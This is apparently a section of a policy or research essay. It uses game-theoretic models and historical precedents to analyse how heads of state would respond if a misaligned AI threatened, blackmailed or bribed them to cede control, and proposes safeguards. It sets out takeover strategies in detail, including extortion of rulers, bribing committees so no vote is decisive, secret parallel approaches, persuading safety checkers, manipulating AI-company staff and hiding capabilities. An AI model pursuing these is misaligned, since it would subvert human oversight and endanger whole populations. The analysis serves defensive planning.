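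Persuading someone to change an opinion or give to a children's charity is also much easier than persuading a ruler to act against his own interests. The AI systems were following instructions to persuade, so their success shows that they are able to persuade people but isn't evidence that they are inclined to manipulate anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a misaligned AI could use the same ability on the people who check whether it is safe. It could reach them much more easily than a president, and if it convinced them, it might not need to approach a president.

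## What leaders threatened by an AI would be likely to do

No head of state is known to have received a threat or an offer from an AI, so predictions about how one would respond are inferences, mainly from human wars, coups and corruption. Some findings should still apply to AI because they concern the leader rather than the enemy. Leaders weigh their own fate as well as their country's, and those who depend on few supporters can accept less in return for a concession. A threat also works only if the leader believes that giving in will save him.

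In Goemans's theory, a losing leader fights on because he fears punishment at home. The biggest difference with an AI is that it would punish him for resisting, and could offer to protect him if he complied, so the same fear would push him to give in. Statistics on how long leaders fight are therefore a poor guide to this case. The offers and threats made to rulers such as Raoul Cédras and Charles Taylor are closer precedents, but they came from governments whose past conduct the rulers could examine. An AI would have no record of keeping its word to rulers, and it might secretly approach many of them at once.

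### Humans and AI in the bargaining model

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applied Fearon's bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI test scores do not show how likely either side is to win and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also be almost certain of winning.

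Commitment problems would be severe too, because the AI's power would be growing, perhaps in sudden jumps. Some likely compromises would themselves change the balance of power they were based on, because an AI becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch and stronger if it wins the right to improve itself. Goldstein also thinks such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities.

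Goldstein deliberately left out the motives of particular leaders, which he thought nobody could predict. He did suggest that a leader might start a war against AI systems to distract people from economic trouble, but his model otherwise treats humanity as a single party. It therefore can't account for a private deal between an AI and a leader, which is possible only because a leader's interests can differ from other people's.

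*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that under present law people and advanced AI systems would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by attacking, whatever the other did, although both would be better off at peace. A contract not to destroy each other would not help, because after a breach the victim would not be around to sue. Courts could enforce smaller bargains, such as trading computing power for a new medicine. The paper therefore proposes letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides come to value future trade more than victory.

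Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, doubts that trade would protect people for long. In his model, an AI that does not care about people gives them no more than their cooperation is worth to it, plus whatever it would lose in a conflict with them. If it can produce 90% as much without them, and they cannot hurt it, it will give up at most a tenth of the resources. Once it can do everything itself, it gives them nothing. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because an AI that is better at every task may still have more valuable things to do than some of those tasks. Mohseni replies that this is not enough, since people's work must also be worth more than the resources they need to live as well as they did before AI.

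A ruler's private deal would be just as fragile, since no court could enforce an AI's promise to keep him in power.

### Comply, resist or resign

Suppose an AI demands control of a country's power grid and threatens to destroy the leader if he refuses. As before, staying in office is worth 1 to him and being destroyed is worth −1. If he complies, the AI keeps its word and leaves him in office with probability *t*, and otherwise destroys him. If he resists, he succeeds and stays in office with probability *r*, and otherwise the AI destroys him. Complying is worth 2*t* − 1 and resisting is worth 2*r* − 1, so he resists only if *r* is greater than *t*. If he can also resign safely, which is worth 0.4, he does so whenever *r* and *t* are both below 0.7.

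| *r* | *t* | Value of resisting | Value of complying | Value of resigning | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Resists |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Complies |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | Resigns |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | Not possible | Resists |

The leader in the last row will probably fail, but he resists because he trusts the AI even less than he trusts his own defences. The leader who resigns saves himself and leaves the threat to his successor. Resigning is less attractive if the AI might come after him anyway. If the chance of that is one in five, resigning is worth only 0.12, and he resigns only if *r* and *t* are both below 0.56.

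This calculation leaves out the country's interests. Suppose *r* is 0.3, *t* is 0.5 and the leader cannot resign safely. He complies, even if the country then permanently loses control of its own affairs and would have had a 30% chance of keeping it by resisting. The country might still prefer to comply if a failed attempt to resist would kill a large part of the population, but a leader who was only protecting himself could give the same reason.

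Nobody knows what *t* would be for a future AI. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence. It checked 525 promises that AI models made to send money or goods in a simulated market. The models kept about a third of them. They kept 57% of the promises in e-mails that the researchers classed as misaligned, and 32% of those in neutral e-mails. The models may have forgotten some of the promises they broke, and an AI capable of threatening a president would presumably forget fewer.

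*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which is mainly about AIs bargaining with each other, suggests that advanced systems might be able to make credible commitments that people cannot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this ability also makes extortion easier. In the example, a higher *t* makes the leader more likely to comply, so an AI that always kept its word could be a more effective blackmailer than a treacherous one.

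A leader's chance of resisting successfully also depends on what other leaders do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a single human authority facing a single AI, and describes one outcome in which both attack and one in which neither does. With many governments, the leaders also have to coordinate with one another. Suppose *r* is 0.2 for a leader who resists alone and 0.8 if the others resist too, while *t* is 0.5. He should resist only if he thinks there is a better than even chance that the others will. If an AI approached each leader in secret, that chance would be very hard to judge.

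### A threat to expose or kill

Good evidence shows that death threats can influence what officials do. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) recounts that in June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign, and that two months later two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and officials.

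In their model, a group that can threaten an official can bribe him for less. Suppose he would do a corrupt favour only for a bribe of at least $10,000, because of the guilt and the risk of getting caught. If the group can also threaten a punishment that he would pay $6,000 to avoid, a bribe of $4,000 is enough. An AI that could both hurt and reward a leader would likewise get his help for a smaller reward.

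But some officials defy threats even when doing so is dangerous. About half of the Colombian mayors had not resigned after two months, although they had much less protection than a head of state. Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found in *Plata y Plomo* that higher pay exposed politicians to more criminal violence, apparently because better-paid politicians were less willing to do criminals favours. Rulers may also defy a threat when they doubt that compliance would protect them, as Saddam Hussein perhaps did in 2003.

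Another weakness of blackmail is that the blackmailer cannot hand the secret back, so an AI could keep a copy and return with another demand. Blackmail can nevertheless last for years. In *Kompromat*, Choy (2020) models governments that tolerate crime while collecting evidence to use against the criminals, and argues that many non-democratic states rely on this method. Such a government still has a use for the people it blackmails, so it has some reason to keep their secrets. Hubert and Little point out that compromising material can also leak by accident, so *t* would be below 1 even for an AI that meant to keep its promise.

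How well blackmail works should depend on what exposure would do to the leader. Suppose exposure would end a prime minister's career but leave him safe, an outcome he values at 0.4. If he complies and the AI exposes him anyway, he has also betrayed his country and may go to prison, which he values at −1. He should comply only if *t* is above 0.7, even if refusing is certain to bring the secret out. A dictator whose generals would kill him over the secret has no such fallback. Blackmail should therefore work better on rulers who are in danger at home. A credible death threat, by contrast, could frighten any leader whose guards cannot stop it.

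### A promise of continued rule

Some rulers already trade their countries' resources for help in staying in power. BBC's *Wagner in Africa* reports that Russia has offered African governments a "regime survival package" in exchange for access to natural resources. Russia took over this business from the Wagner mercenary group, which had supplied soldiers, political advice and influence campaigns. According to The Russia Program (2024), Wagner charged little in advance and took payment in business deals, usually involving gold, diamonds or other easily sold goods. IDA, an American security policy research institute, notes that Russian companies of this kind kept finding customers despite failing to reduce the threats they were hired to fight.

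Selectorate theory would predict such sales, since the ruler gets protection in exchange for the country's minerals. An AI might be able to offer much more. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials that even dictators now depend on. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would have almost no winning coalition left to satisfy, so he could sell nearly anything the country owned.

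He would also be taking a great risk. Forethought warns that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only appeared loyal, and that the systems might later seize power themselves. A ruler who had replaced his generals with such a system would have nobody left to help him resist. Accepting the offer would therefore lower his *r* and give the AI less reason to keep its word.

The mercenary business is also an imperfect guide because Russia wants other African clients and may lose them if it openly betrays one, while an AI that betrayed a secret partner might not damage its reputation at all. Rulers also hire foreign fighters for different reasons. In *Did Wagner Succeed*, Giustozzi, de Deus Pereira and Lewis write that a nationalist military regime such as Mali's wanted to reassert its sovereignty, and warn that relying on foreign contractors can create a new dependency. Rulers who care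 about their independence, or who distrust any powerful subordinate, might refuse an AI's protection.

How much a ruler could demand for his help would also depend on how many others could provide it. Mohseni finds that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups, they compete by accepting less and less until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. An AI looking for somewhere to build data centres could tell ten rulers that a neighbour was about to accept. A ruler with the only factory able to make an essential chip could demand far more, and might keep that advantage until the AI learned to do without the factory.

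### A leader who already faces ruin

For the leader of a mixed regime in the earlier illustration, fighting on is worth −0.70. If an AI that kept its word were certain to save him, he would accept its help at any *t* above 0.15. If an AI that kept its word would win the war for him only half the time, *t* would have to be above 0.30. In both cases, he would accept help from an AI that he thought would probably betray him.

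Two historical cases offer some support for this prediction. The hard-liners among Athens's Four Hundred were ready to trade the city's defences for their lives, and Germany's leaders gambled on the submarine campaign of 1917. A leader who accepted an AI's offer would be doing both, giving away something that belonged to the country and gambling on an unlikely rescue.

But few losing leaders are so desperate. With the same payoffs, the average for defeated leaders in Chiozza and Goemans's records was about 0.15. A leader who could expect that much from settling would need *t* to be above about 0.58, even if the AI's help were certain to work. The statistical evidence that endangered leaders gamble is also mixed.

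Other people may also stop a desperate leader, as Argentina's officers stopped Leopoldo Galtieri in 1982. This check depends on the leader needing officers to carry out his orders. If an AI could run the war without them, one desperate person might be able to accept its offer on behalf of the whole country, and the danger would be greater than past wars suggest.

If prospect theory is right, a leader who could retire safely, with no punishment to fear, might still take the AI's offer because he cannot bear to accept a loss.

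### Sharing the decision

An obvious precaution is to prevent any one person from being able to give an AI what it wants. Forethought recommends that no individual direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments buy such systems from several suppliers. Using several suppliers would also make a single misaligned system less likely to control a whole army.

However, a group is not always harder to bribe than one person. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) describes a way to bribe a committee without paying anything. Suppose three ministers vote by majority on a concession that all of them dislike. The AI promises each minister slightly more than enough to compensate him for the concession, but only if his vote is decisive. A minister then gains by voting yes if the other two split, and his vote makes no difference if they agree, so each has a reason to vote yes. When all three do,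 no single vote is decisive and the AI owes nothing.

This scheme fails if the ministers do not believe the AI would pay. Dal Bó also found that voters can protect themselves by making binding agreements with each other. But a committee can be cheap to buy even without such elaborate promises. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) gives an example in which three members each dislike a proposal by a private amount between 0 and 1, and two votes are enough to pass it. An outsider who bribes only two members must pay 2 in total to be sure of winning. If she bribes all three, a total of about 0.9 is enough, because each member thinks his vote is less likely to matter. By the same reasoning, she would have to pay 3 if the proposal needed all three votes.

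This is a good argument for requiring unanimity before a government makes a concession to an AI. But letting any one of several officials order a shutdown is better than requiring unanimity for that too, even at the risk of some false alarms. If everyone had to consent, the AI could prevent a shutdown by bribing or frightening one person.

A government could also require a public vote on any agreement with an AI. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) models settlements that need approval from citizens as well as leaders. Citizens could block a deal that served only the leader, but war would follow if either the leader or the citizens rejected the terms. The rule would also do little to stop a leader from making a secret deal, for example by approving data centres without mentioning the AI.

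### Succession and protection for leaders who report

If a government has a clear way to replace its leader, killing him achieves less. Iran's government, for example, survived Ali Khamenei's death. Clear succession also makes it easier for a threatened leader to resign. If the AI's only leverage is a personal secret of his, it may have none over an honest successor. But it can repeat a death threat to the next person, and the FARC made such threats to hundreds of mayors at once. Dal Bó and colleagues also note that a group may attack an official in the hope of getting a more cooperative replacement, so an obvious heir who was easy to bribe could put the leader in greater danger.

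Nobody appears to have published a plan for protecting leaders who report an approach from an AI. Such protection could make a large difference to a leader near ruin. Suppose he could report the offer and go into exile, which is worth 0.2 if the host protects him and −1 if it does not. If he thought the host was 80% likely to protect him, exile would be worth −0.04, and he would prefer the AI's offer only if *t* was above 0.48, rather than above 0.15. As Taylor's case showed, the host would need a lasting reason to keep its promise.

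Protection from blackmail would have to cover whatever the AI threatens to reveal. An amnesty for anything the leader confessed would remove much of the AI's leverage, but a corrupt leader might falsely claim that an AI had threatened him in order to get one. Dal Bó and colleagues found a similar trade-off in immunity from prosecution, which protects honest officials from false charges and can reduce corruption where courts are weak, but also makes corrupt officials harder to punish. One compromise would be to protect the leader from prison but require him to leave office, which would give him the safe retirement worth 0.4 in the example.

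Governments could also reveal politicians' secrets before anyone used them. Nalepa and Sonin (2020) show in *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* that a disclosure law which forces out compromised politicians makes it impossible to blackmail them. But an incumbent may prefer no such law, because a rival who might be hiding something is easier to defeat. They found support for this in data from post-communist Europe.

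### Agreements among states

If governments agreed to tell one another about every approach from an AI, a leader who received a threat would be less likely to think he was alone. In the earlier example, this could persuade him that the others would resist, which would raise his chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8. The agreement would also make it harder for an AI to play rulers off against each other. Mohseni notes that suppliers who jointly control something the AI needs can avoid undercutting one another.

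But the AI would then have more reason to reward the first ruler who broke the agreement. Other governments could not easily distinguish a ruler who had received no offer from one who had secretly accepted. They might find it easier to check for concessions than for conversations, by inspecting large data centres and tracking which AI systems could give orders to armed forces. Inspectors would still miss a concession that looked like ordinary policy. Governments may also have no office ready to receive a report, since defence planning has traditionally focused on human enemies, as Generous and colleagues observe.

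Other proposals would make resistance easier without relying on a frightened leader to confess. Goldstein recommends measuring better what AI systems can do and limiting how quickly they improve. Mohseni says governments should track how much AI still depends on human labour, chips and power, and should keep their ability to penalise it. He warns against a rule that halts any AI just for being very capable, because even a well-meaning system would then have a reason to hide its abilities. He also thinks people should secure commitments from AI while they can still stop its development, because it would have more bargaining power later.

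Protecting heads of state would achieve little if an AI could get the same help from someone less protected. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests that a small fraction of people inside AI companies might weaken the security around a system in return for extreme personal gain. An AI would probably make offers to those people before it made offers to presidents, so a duty to report offers, and protection for those who report them, would need to start with AI company staff.
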